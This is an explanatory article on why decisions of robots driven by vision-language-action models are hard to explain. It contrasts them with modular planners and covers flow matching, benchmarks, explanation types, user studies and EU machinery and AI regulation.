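# Explaining the decisions of robots controlled by generative AI

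## How generative models make a robot's decisions

Robots increasingly run on large generative models, which are neural networks like those that produce text and images, trained further to produce movement. Such a model receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink" and returns targets for the motors. Its output doesn't include a reason for going round the table on the left or picking up a plate by its rim. Research on explaining these decisions tries to recover the reason, whether for engineers who repair faults or for people who work next to the robot. How hard this is depends a good deal on the design of the robot's software, and the older design is easier to explain.

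### The modular robot

A classical mobile robot divides the work among separate modules. A perception module turns camera and laser readings into a list of objects with positions. A mapping module places those objects, and the robot itself, on a map. A planner searches the map for a route, usually the one with the lowest total penalty, and a controller turns the route into wheel speeds many times a second. Engineers define the data that passes between the modules, so they can log it and read it later. If the robot takes the long way round a warehouse, someone can open the log, find that the map showed a pallet in the short aisle, and check the camera frame to see that the perception module had labelled a shadow as a pallet.

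Many such robots run on ROS, an open-source framework of common tools and standards for building robot software and connecting its parts. Washabaugh (2026), in *NVIDIA Isaac ROS 5.0 Advances Agentic, Open Source Robotics Development*, puts the number of its users at nearly 1.3 million. The log has limits, because the perception module is now usually a neural network too, and engineers can't simply read off why it mistook a shadow for a pallet. They can still trace the error to that module. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, make the same contrast: engineers can inspect a traditional robot's motion and control models because they built them to be inspected, but when a robot with a generative model fails, they can do little except watch its behaviour.

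### Where the generative model goes

A generative model can write a plan or a program and leave the movement to other modules. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is of this type. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents it as a model that orchestrates tools and lets several robots work together. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes a similar trend at the chipmaker NVIDIA and elsewhere, in which AI agents write interpretable code for physical robots. A person can read the plan or the code and check each step against what the robot did, but why the model wrote that plan rather than another is still an open question.

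The model can also replace the modules and map images and a text instruction directly to robot movements. Roboticists call the part of a robot's software that maps what it observes to what it does next a *policy*, and a generative policy of this kind is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. A VLA need not produce anything a person can read between receiving the images and outputting the movements.

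Finally, a model can write text about the scene and the task before it produces the movement, which researchers call embodied chain of thought. In practice, the designs overlap. For example, π0.5 writes a few words before it produces a movement. This VLA, from the American company Physical Intelligence, is often used in studies of how such models work internally.

### One decision of π0.5

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested the π0.5 model on two-armed wheeled robots in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. Suppose one of these robots is in a kitchen and is told to "put away the dishes".

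The software first cuts the camera pictures into patches, and a vision encoder turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that fills one slot in the model's input. The software also turns the words of the instruction into tokens. It rounds the robot's joint angles, gripper positions, torso height and base speed, writes them as text, and turns that text into tokens too.

All the tokens go into the vision-language part, a network that was trained on images and text from the web before it was used for robots. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026), it has about 3 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. The network is a transformer, which means that each layer recomputes the numbers for every token using the numbers for other tokens. These intermediate numbers are called the network's activations.

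Out of the vision-language part comes a short piece of text, the subtask: "pick up the plate". A smaller network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, then produces the movement. It reads from the vision-language part at every layer, so it draws on the images as well as on the subtask. Black and colleagues write the whole decision as a product of two probabilities:

p(a, s | o, ℓ) = p(a | o, s) · p(s | o, ℓ)

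Here ℓ is the instruction, o the observation (the images and the robot's own state), s the subtask and a the movement. The factor for the movement does not include the instruction, so "put away the dishes" can affect the arms only through the subtask text, such as "pick up the plate". The subtask text is therefore a real cause of what the robot does, which one cannot assume of language model text in general. However, it does not specify which plate, arm or grip to use. The action expert determines those from the images, without putting them into words.

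Physical Intelligence did not release π0.5's subtask prediction, according to Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*. The public version therefore takes an instruction and produces movement, with no text in between.

The action expert outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements generated all at once. A chunk has 50 steps in the experiments of Grant and colleagues, which would cover one second of motion on the household robots, since they run at 50 steps a second. Those robots need 18 or 19 numbers per step for their arms, grippers, torso and base, so a single decision consists of about 900 numbers. Simple feedback controllers then move the joints towards these targets. Black and colleagues added no trajectory planner or collision detection. The system also contains no map with a planned route and no scored list of possible grasps.

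### From noise to movement

The action expert computes the 900 numbers in several steps. It starts with random noise and reshapes it into a movement, a procedure called flow matching. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) introduced this procedure into VLAs with the predecessor of π0.5.

During training, the software takes a chunk x₁ that a human demonstrator performed, draws a chunk x₀ of pure noise from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and mixes them in a random proportion t between 0 and 1:

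x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

As t grows, the mixture travels in a straight line from the noise to the demonstration, at the constant velocity x₁ − x₀. The network, v, receives the mixture, the value of t and everything it reads from the vision-language part, c for short. Training adjusts its parameters to make the following error small on average:

‖ v(x_t, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖²

On the robot there is no demonstration to aim at, and the learned velocity takes its place. The software draws fresh noise x, sets t to 0 and repeats one update:

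x ← x + δ · v(x, t, c), then t ← t + δ

With δ = 0.1, t reaches 1 after ten steps, and x is then the action chunk. Because c contains the images and the text, changing an image or a word can change the velocity at every step.

For a single joint, if the noise is −0.4 and the demonstrated value is 0.6, the velocity is 1.0, and ten steps of 0.1 cover the distance exactly. In real data, many demonstrations pass through the same mixture of noise and demonstrated movement, and a squared error drives the network towards the average of their velocities. If half of the demonstrators went round a box on the left and half on the right, the two groups overlap close to the noise, and the average velocity points somewhere between them. Further along, the groups separate, and the velocity leads to one side or the other depending on the value of x. This is a large part of the method's appeal, because a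 network that predicted the average movement directly would steer the robot into the box.

To generate a movement, the model samples only the initial noise. The ten updates that follow involve no randomness, so the same noise, images and text give the same chunk. With new noise, the robot may pass the box on the other side even in an identical scene. The subtask text can add more randomness if the software samples its words instead of taking the most likely ones. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces the random starting point with one built from the actions that the robot has just carried out.

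VLAs also differ in how the action part accesses the images and the words. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, the action part has 32 layers, which alternate between taking input from the vision-language part and processing the movement itself. By default, only every fourth layer receives the words. Neither GR00T N1.7 nor π0.5 has a dedicated component that links the word "plate" to an object in the picture. Wulff and Cangelosi point out that any such link has to form implicitly during training.

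### What the models learn from

Training is mostly imitation. People steer robots through tasks, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrated chunk, given the observation and the instruction. Black and colleagues used more than 10,000 hours of robot data for π0. The training data for π0.5 included only about 400 hours from mobile robots in homes, and 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase came from other sources, such as other robots and captioned pictures from the web. People also supply the subtask texts. Annotators labelled stretches of robot data with phrases like "adjust the blanket", and expert users talked robots through whole tasks, one command at a time.

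The subtask text imitates the way annotators describe a stretch of behaviour. This matters for explanation because nobody appears to have recorded why a demonstrator chose one grip over another, so the model had no such reasons to imitate. Later training relies less on human examples. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence presented π\*0.6 with a method that uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the robot's own attempts, judged by whether they succeed.

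Researchers widely use LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks in four suites, to compare VLAs. Three suites vary the positions of the objects, the objects themselves and the goal, respectively, and the fourth consists of longer tasks. The score is the share of rollouts, or complete attempts at a task, that succeed, and the simulator checks whether each one reached the goal. When Grant and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, it succeeded in 91% to 99% of rollouts, depending on the suite.

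These numbers overstate the models' abilities. Grant and colleagues cite tests in which shifting the objects slightly cut the scores of π0 and the original OpenVLA to zero on all LIBERO tasks, and that of π0.5 to 38% at best. A high score shows that a policy can repeat the tasks it was trained on in the same layout, but not whether it uses vision to find the object. Newer benchmarks are far from solved. The leading score on RoboDojo-Sim was 36.05 at the start of December 2026, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

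### The leading models in late 2026

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable VLA. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) reports success rates of 96% on a Mercedes-Benz production line and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, a task the earlier model never managed.

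NVIDIA had introduced GR00T 2 the day before. Docca reports that it ranks among the top three on four newer benchmarks, and that on 50 tasks it averaged 71% success after one demonstration of each and 95% after five. NVIDIA calls it a world action model because it predicts future camera images together with the actions. This lets it learn from ordinary video of people at work. 易 (2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that it was trained on about 403,000 hours of human video and 23,500 hours of data from remote-controlled robots. An engineer can look at the predicted images, but needs experiments to determine whether the robot's movements depend on them.

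Physical Intelligence's models have reached version π0.7, which folded clothes on two industrial arms without having seen a folding demonstration on those arms, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). The company now rents out its latest models over the internet, according to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which does not name a version. General-purpose models have also entered the field. According to 易, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on the RoboLab-120 benchmark but needed 18.56 seconds for each inference. The fast version of GR00T 2 takes about an eighth of a second, but a cup can slip from a gripper during either delay.

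Researchers need a model's weights, the full set of its parameters, to look inside it. NVIDIA planned to publish the weights of GR00T 2 in December 2026. Until outside researchers have studied them, the evidence on what happens inside a VLA comes from π0.5, the GR00T N1 series and other models of that generation, and it may not apply to the newest models.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

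An explanation of a robot's decision is an account of why the robot did what it did, in terms a person can follow. It is *faithful* if it names what actually produced the decision, and *plausible* if it sounds right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. People judge plausibility by looking at the scene and asking what would have influenced them in the robot's place, but the network may have reached its decision differently. Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful with an *intervention*, in which they change one input or internal quantity, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the action changes.

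Grant and colleagues describe a case where a plausible explanation of a robot's action is not faithful. A VLA picks up a tin of alphabet soup on command and puts it into a basket. If asked why the arm let go where it did, almost any onlooker would say that the basket was there. But when the researchers moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the policy dropped the soup off the table onto the floor. If the sight of the basket had guided the arm, the soup would have landed in the basket. A faithful explanation would have to involve something else, perhaps where the basket stood during training.

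## What an explanation of a robot's decision must contain

Anyone who asks why the arm dropped the soup wants to know why its gripper opened there instead of over the basket. Most questions about a robot's decision contain a comparison like this, and a useful answer identifies what made the difference. This is easiest to see with a classical route planner, because its log records every quantity used to make the choice.

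### One route and not another

A hospital delivery robot has to take a blood sample to the laboratory. Route A runs 12 metres along the main corridor, and route B runs 17 metres through a side passage. The planner counts one point per metre and adds a penalty for obstacles. Three people are standing in the main corridor, at 3 points each, and a chair in the side passage adds 1 point:

A: 12 + 9 = 21

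B: 17 + 1 = 18

The planner chooses the lower total, so the robot takes B.

A nurse asks why a robot didn't use the main corridor. The answer is a *contrastive explanation*, which gives the reasons for choosing one option over another. The main corridor, route A, is 5 points better on distance but 8 points worse on obstacles, so it is 3 points worse overall. For the nurse, that becomes "the main corridor is shorter, but there are three people in it". The explanation leaves out factors that affect both routes equally, such as the robot's width, even though they also shaped the plan.

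Halilovic, Krivic and Canal (2024), in *Towards Probabilistic Planning of Explanations for Robot Navigation*, write that people's questions about plans usually take this form. They separate such questions from those about failures, where a person wants to know what stopped the robot. People often don't state the alternative they have in mind, so an accurate explanation can fail to answer their question. If the nurse expected the robot to wait for the corridor to clear, comparing the two routes doesn't explain why it didn't wait, and the planner may never have considered waiting.

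A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have led to a different decision. With an obstacle penalty of p, route A's total is 12 + p, so the robot would choose it if 12 + p < 18, that is, if p < 6. With one fewer person in the corridor, the routes would have tied at 18, and with two fewer, the robot would have taken route A. It is equally true that the robot would have taken route A if the side passage had been more than 20 metres long. And if an engineer multiplied all obstacle penalties by a factor w, the robot would choose route A when 12 + 9w < 17 + w, so for any w below 0.625. The nurse can act on the number of people in the corridor, and the engineer on w.

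A counterfactual is also a prediction, so people can test it. Two people can step out of the corridor to see whether the robot changes its route. The answer "the main corridor was blocked" is false, though it sounds right, because route A was open, with a penalty. A nurse who believed that answer would expect the robot to avoid the corridor whenever anyone was standing there, and would be surprised to see it drive past a single person.

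The result also depends on the penalty of 9 being correct. If two of the three "people" were coat stands, a correct count would have sent the robot down the main corridor. An explanation that stops at the penalty would not show this error, so an explanation has to go back far enough to include the steps where an error could have occurred.

Whether an explanation is faithful also depends on which program supplies the reasons. *WHY* (2017) describes software that reports a robot navigator's confidence and its reasons for preferring one action to another. These reasons come from the controller's own reasoning. The paper adds that the same software could run alongside any other robot controller, learn a model of the space, and use that model to produce explanations. Those explanations would give the parallel model's reasons, so if the controller turned left for some other reason, the explanation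 would be plausible but not faithful.

### The wrong cup

The delivery robot also has an arm. A patient asks for the blue cup on a trolley, and the arm picks up the white one beside it. Comparing the costs of two routes doesn't explain this mistake, and several different causes would look the same to the patient.

*Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons why a two-armed kitchen robot might fail to do what it was asked. The speech recognition may have misheard the request. The vision software may have mistaken one object for another or missed the right one. The object may have been out of reach, or the grasp may have failed. Nobody may have configured the robot for that object or action. The paper points out that "Why didn't you pick the apple?" has one answer when the apple is out of reach and another when the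 robot hasn't detected it.

For the cup, an answer has to cover the instruction as the software received it, the object it matched to the words "blue cup", whether it had detected the blue cup, and whether the arm could have reached and held that cup. Each possible cause implies a different change that would have helped. Moving a jug would have helped if it hid the cup, pulling the trolley closer would have helped if the cup stood too far back, and repeating the request would have helped only if the robot had misheard it.

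The level of detail in an explanation matters as much as which items it includes. A one-second movement of π0.5 consists of about 900 numbers, and listing them would be accurate but useless. The patient needs an explanation in terms of objects and places. If the question is why the gripper took the cup by its rim, the answer must be more detailed and include the direction of the handle and the space around it. *Explainable Robot Navigation* (Halilovic, 2025) distinguishes two such levels for mobile robots. Task-level explanations concern goals such as "bring me a book", while path-level explanations concern what the objects along the way allow the robot to do. For example, a door can open, so the robot need not treat it as a wall. A task-level explanation can also use this knowledge, as when the robot asks someone to move a chair out of its way because chairs can be moved.

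### Who asks, and when

Besides "why this?" and "why not that?", people ask what the robot will do next and why it failed. The question they ask and what would count as an answer depend largely on who they are. The table applies this to the delivery robot.

| Who asks | Typical question | Content of the answer | Timing | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander in the corridor | What will it do next? | The next movement: "turning left" | Before the robot moves | A light, an arrow or a few spoken words |
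| Operator, such as a nurse | Why not the main corridor? Why has it stopped? | The deciding difference, and what the operator can do about it | On request, or when something surprising happens | A sentence or two, perhaps with a picture |
| Engineer | Which part of the software went wrong? | Detections, costs, software version, and a way to rerun the decision with one input changed | Afterwards, across many runs | Logs, plots and replays |
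| Accident investigator | What did the robot detect and do before the collision? | A complete record with times, including whatever doesn't fit the likely story | Perhaps months later | Data that nobody has edited or summarised |

Because a summary leaves things out, it helps the nurse, but an investigator can't rely on it. An explanation that software writes after a collision can't replace a recording made at the time.

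It makes sense for a robot to explain an action that surprises the people who live or work with it. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) covers robots whose software keeps explicit lists of beliefs (what it treats as true) and intentions (what it is trying to do). A study for the paper found that home robots should explain unexpected actions by giving the main circumstances, the relevant beliefs and the intention. The software therefore stores which actions each user would expect next and explains the others. If one resident has ordered the robot to clean the kitchen, only the other resident needs to be told why it is going there.

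In *When to explain*, Love, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) had a partly autonomous robot fetch objects for eight older adults and explain its failures. The participants generally wanted short, direct explanations, but after a failure they needed details they could act on. Their preferences also changed with the situation, so asking for them once and storing the answer may not work well.

Halilovic and colleagues treat explaining as an action that the robot's planner can schedule, like driving or fetching. Their model covers whether an explanation is a picture or text, detailed or sparse, long or short, and about one decision or the whole plan. In their example, a library robot arrives late with a book for a visitor who has a 0.6 probability of preferring text and a 0.4 probability of preferring pictures. The robot shows a picture anyway, because the software draws preferences at random to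 imitate the way people vary. The probabilities are made up for the example, and a real robot would need data on its users.

### Decisions in sequence

Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that research on explaining AI has concentrated too much on single decisions, such as labelling a picture. A robot makes a series of decisions, and each depends on earlier ones and on what it makes possible later. Methods that show which inputs influenced an action can miss these dependencies. Suppose the delivery robot turns away from the laboratory because it has to recharge first. Its camera picture at that moment shows an empty corridor, which doesn't explain the turn.

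Earlier decisions can even reverse the answer. Suppose the main corridor is empty when the robot sets off, so it takes route A, and three people step out in front of it after 4 metres. Continuing costs the remaining 8 metres plus a penalty of 9, or 17 points. Going back and taking route B costs 4 + 18 = 22, so the robot drives on past the people. In general, after d metres the comparison is

21 − d against 18 + d

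and continuing is cheaper once d exceeds 1.5. A nurse who saw the robot avoid three people in the morning and drive past three in the afternoon would think it erratic. The planner applied the same rule both times, but an explanation has to mention when the people appeared.

According to Baier and colleagues, there are also more things to explain. One is the sequence of decisions itself, with its goals and the influences on it. Another is the algorithm that produced the sequence, which mostly interests technical users. A third is the robot's representation of its environment, including where it differs from reality. They leave open how to account for events that the robot's model didn't contain, how to explain a change of plan, and how to present a plan with hundreds or thousands of steps. *Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs* (2026) adds that the causes lie within a sequence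 of decisions, and that the software has to identify them from noisy and uncertain data.

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people worked on a physical task with a robot that failed repeatedly. How much they trusted the robot and how intelligent they thought it was depended on its earlier failures as well as the latest one. Both ratings fell less when the robot kept failing in the same way than when its failures varied. Someone who receives an explanation of a robot's fourth failure has therefore already formed a view of the robot from the first three.

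### Fitting the answer to what a person believes

The same explanation can be new to one nurse and tedious to another. Gebellí, Hriscu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explainable Robots Using LLMs*, treat explaining as closing the gap between the robot's model of itself, M_robot, and a person's model of the robot, M_human(M_robot). The robot can't observe the person's model, so it uses an estimate, M_robot(M_human(M_robot)). An explanation should address the differences between M_robot and that estimate.

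In their system, a language model summarises the last five minutes of the robot's log and looks up the rules that developers wrote for such situations. It also reads a profile of the user, which another language model compiles from that person's past questions and actions. The researchers replayed two months of logs from a robot that patrols a hospital and simulated questions from three kinds of user. A nurse who had never used the system got a long answer, and a regular user got a short one. A nurse back from a month's holiday got a detailed answer that referred to earlier conversations.

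The later system by Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues stores what each user has learned as a list of short statements, such as "The robot can be obstructed by obstacles". To account for forgetting, it sets the probability that a user still knows something after time t to e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of forgetting. In the best version, a language model first wrote a full explanation. The software then searched the user's list for related statements and, if it found any, called the model again to shorten the text.

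With a medium threshold for what counts as related, explanations of a topic the user had met a week earlier were 39% shorter than those for a user with no history. After a month, they were 26% shorter. Explanations of unfamiliar topics were only 3% to 4% shorter, which is desirable because there was nothing to leave out. The process took almost four seconds on average, too slow for a bystander about to step in front of the robot.

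All the users were simulated, and the main measure was length, so it is unknown whether real users would understand more. The researchers read a tenth of the explanations and found them truthful, but they had given the language model the cause of each event, which nobody knows for a robot that runs on a VLA. Personalising an explanation does not make it faithful, and doing it well can make a wrong explanation more convincing.

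Sometimes the user and the robot disagree about facts in the world rather than about the robot itself. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) discusses such cases, with a green mug as the example. If the patient calls a cup blue and the vision software has labelled it green, explaining how the robot grasps objects will not help. The explanation has to show that they disagree about the colour, and either the patient or the software may be wrong.

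### What happens when robots explain themselves to people

People are poor judges of how well they have understood an explanation, as a five-week trial in a rehabilitation unit for mostly elderly patients showed. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants who worked alongside a patrol robot. The robot sent alarms to their phones, for example when it found a patient on the floor, and some alarms included a button for further explanation. The staff repeatedly answered six multiple-choice questions about how the robot worked, such as how it detected a closed door, and rated how sure they were of their answers.

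Nineteen people answered questions before and after an introductory tutorial. On topics the tutorial covered, the share of correct answers rose from 13% to 42%. On topics it didn't cover, average confidence rose from 0.16 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the share of correct answers went from 24% to 30%. That increase could easily be chance, and blind guessing among the five options would give 20%. Later, staff who spent more hours logged in to the system were more confident about features they had no way of learning about (a correlation of 0.30) and answered fewer of those questions correctly (−0.40). The researchers suspect that people filled the gaps in their knowledge with intuitions that nothing corrected.

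The trial did not compare staff who received explanations with staff who didn't, so it provides little evidence about the explanations' effects. But it is evidence against the common practice of evaluating an explanation only by asking people whether it helped.

*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) relied on ratings of that kind. Two blind or visually impaired people and ten sighted people in eye masks held the harness of a four-legged guide robot as it led them along a hallway. A language model turned the robot's data into spoken comments of at most eight words. In one condition, the model received data only on the obstacles the camera had detected. In another, it also received the planned route. In the last, it received the route and a longer history of obstacles, and it commented every two seconds instead of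 every three. Each participant walked two paths under each condition and gave ratings out of five.

| What the language model received | Interval between comments | Satisfaction with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 3 s | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and route | 3 s | 3.74 |
| Longer obstacle history and route | 2 s | 3.26 |

Only the difference between the last two rows was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Trust followed the same pattern, at 3.81 against 3.49, but that difference was not significant after the correction. Since the last condition changed both the history and the frequency, the experiment can't separate their effects. Sighted participants complained of too many comments but the two visually impaired participants did not, which suggests that blindfolded volunteers are an imperfect substitute for the people who would use such a robot.

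When the system had route information, its comments sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there. One participant noticed and became less satisfied. Both visually impaired participants said they trusted the robot because it sounded definite, and one said "it wasn't guessing". But a language model can phrase a false announcement just as firmly as a true one, and someone who can't see the hallway has few ways to tell them apart. The model also received no route costs or rejected routes, so it could describe what the robot was about to do but had no basis for saying why the robot chose that route over another.

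In other studies, explanations have often raised trust less than their designers hoped. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022), people watched two simulated robots play a board game, one of which explained its moves while the other only announced them. Participants found the explaining robot more lively and human-like, but not more competent, intelligent, likeable or safe. In *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, Welzel and Wohlrab simulated a conflict between a robot that had to come close to do its job and a person who wanted to keep some distance. Giving people more control over the outcome raised their trust, but the robot's explanations made no significant difference.

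Explanations may help trust recover more than they prevent its initial loss. In *When Robots Say No*, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that refused to help them immediately. Trust dropped by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time when the robot gave an explanation.

There is less evidence on what form an explanation should take. Halilovic reports that people in a user study of robot navigation preferred pictures with text to either alone in most situations, but this is a finding about preference rather than understanding. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites work in which a robot's explanations failed to improve understanding or decisions, and other work in which offering several levels of explanation did improve comprehension. Rosenthal and Carter (2021), in *Impact of Explanation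 on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, gave the robot's supervisors a second task and measured how willing they were to work on it while the robot ran unattended, which also captures reliance rather than understanding. To test understanding, a researcher could ask the nurse which way the delivery robot will go with one person in the corridor, then run the robot to check the answer.

### What European law and IEEE 7001 ask for

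The delivery robot counts as machinery in the European Union, where *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for such products. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to CEGate's *The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). It excludes machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories. It also excludes motor vehicles, so self-driving cars fall under other rules.

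Annex III of the regulation contains two requirements that bear on explanation, for machines whose behaviour evolves by itself or whose logic lets them operate with varying levels of autonomy. First, the control system must make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of software that performs a safety function. The data must remain available for one year so that an authority with a reasoned request can check that the machine conforms to the rules. Second, the machine must, where relevant, tell operators in a comprehensible way what it is going to do and why.

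The recording requirement would cover the software that stops the delivery robot in front of a person, but probably not the choice of the wrong cup. The requirement to communicate reasons is broader, but none of the regulation's 38 definitions covers "explanation", and the regulation sets no test for whether a stated reason is the real one.

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must log events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The systems must also be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Separately, people significantly affected by certain decisions in areas such as employment and credit have a right to an explanation, though this right was not written for decisions such as a robot's choice of route.

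*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended both laws and changed how these rules apply to robots. The AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, according to the explainer *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. The European Commission must instead write the corresponding requirements, including those on logs, into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* cautions that the effect will depend on what those acts contain. In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards developed for the AI Act.

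The amendment also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. For stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products that remain directly under the Act, such as medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

IEEE 7001 is a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE on the transparency of autonomous systems. It has no application date. It comes closest to treating explanation as dependent on the audience, with separate levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, the lower levels require documentation and training material. At higher levels, a user must be able to ask why the system has just done something and, higher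 still, what it would do in a situation the user describes. The delivery robot's planner can meet this last requirement by changing the number of people in the corridor and adding up the two totals again.

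## Why these models are hard to explain

If the hospital replaces the delivery robot's planner with a vision-language-action model (VLA), the nurse can still ask why the robot didn't take the main corridor. But nobody can answer by adding up a total for each route, because the VLA doesn't compute these totals. Other questions are hard to answer for other reasons, so it helps to know which reason applies to each question.

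### No rejected routes and no costs

A vision-language-action (VLA) model doesn't work out a movement towards the main corridor, evaluate it and reject it, so there is no rejected option in the model to point to when someone asks "why not the main corridor?"

In *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, Schneider (2024) describes generative AI as a shift from systems that recognise things to systems that produce them. A network that recognises objects in photographs usually gives every label on its list a score, so an engineer can see that "cup" got 0.6 and "bowl" 0.3. There is no such list for movements that consist of 900 numbers each, a problem that many older explanation methods didn't face.

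An engineer can find out what else the robot might have done by sampling the model again with new noise. If 80 of 100 samples turn the robot towards the side passage and 20 towards the main corridor, the model could have chosen the main corridor. These frequencies don't explain the choice, because they would be the same whether the model avoids people or the demonstrators simply preferred the side passage four times out of five. To tell these explanations apart, the engineer has to take the people out of the scene and sample again. Engineers can therefore answer "What would it have done if...?" by experiment, but they can't look up the answer to "why not A?" because the model doesn't store one.

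### Activations without names

Suppose a patient wants to know whether the robot that took the white cup had detected the blue one. In a modular robot, someone can check the list of detected objects, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) has only activations, and a single activation rarely stands for something a person could name.

A network can represent more things than it has activations by giving each thing a pattern across several activations instead of an activation of its own. In a made-up network with two activations, a plate is (1, 0), a cup is (0.6, 0.8) and an open drawer is (−0.6, 0.8). A value of 0.8 in the second activation could mean a cup or an open drawer. A plate next to an open drawer adds up to (0.4, 0.8), which is close to the pattern for a cup. Real networks have thousands of activations per token and far more things to represent.

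Researchers can train a small extra network, called a probe, to read a fact such as the cup's position from the activations. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites work that used probes to find object attributes and spatial relations inside OpenVLA, but adds that finding information in a model doesn't prove that the model uses it to decide. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) makes the same point about the location of the object named in the instruction. A successful probe can show the patient that the network contained the blue cup's position, but not whether that information guided the arm.

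### The named object or its usual place

When a robot fetches the soup as asked, it may be following the instruction or repeating a path it learned for that scene. If the tin of soup stood in the same place in every demonstration, the robot would move the same way in either case.

The standard LIBERO tests can't separate them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test tasks are the training tasks, with differences in the objects' starting positions too small to see. And if each scene comes with only one instruction, the images already determine the instruction:

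p(a | o, ℓ) = p(a | o)

A policy that ignores its instructions can fit the demonstrations as well as one that follows them. *LangForce* (2026) tested this by training a vision-language-action model on images alone. That model succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions.

To find out what a policy relies on, researchers have to break the link between object, place and words. Three possible rules then predict different behaviour:

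| Change to the test | The arm goes to the named object | The scene triggers a learned path | The words trigger a learned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Blank instruction | Has no target | Succeeds | Has no path to follow |
| Target object moved | Succeeds | Goes to the old place | Goes to the old place |
| Another object in the scene named | Fetches that object | Fetches the original object | Goes where the newly named object stood in its own training task |

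Zhou and colleagues told policies to put salad dressing in a basket. When they swapped the dressing for a tin of soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm made nearly the same movement as before. The low scores on moved objects mentioned earlier also come from their benchmark, and the policies that received them succeed in more than 90% of attempts on the standard tests.

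In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA-OFT with a blank instruction. It did about as well as it had with the instruction on the suite that varies the objects, and did much worse only on the suite of longer tasks. They then changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items in the scene. Success dropped almost to zero, and the arm still tended to carry out the original task. For OpenVLA-OFT on these tasks, the evidence favours the view that the scene triggers the robot's actions, rather than the instruction.

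The policies still relied on their cameras. When all camera images were black, success rates fell to nearly zero. When only the outside camera's images were black and the wrist camera still worked, three models succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. Even a robot following a learned path seems to need some visual guidance, at least near the object.

In other models, words in the instruction trigger particular movements. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recombined instructions and layouts in a coffee-making task. GR00T N1.6 chose correctly every time when the instruction gave a position, such as "top", but only 5% of the time when it gave a colour. The word "red" triggered a downward movement wherever the red object was. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) identifies a similar failure in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The new instruction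 and the training task can also both influence a policy's movements. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), changed instructions led to grasps around both the newly named object and the one from the training task.

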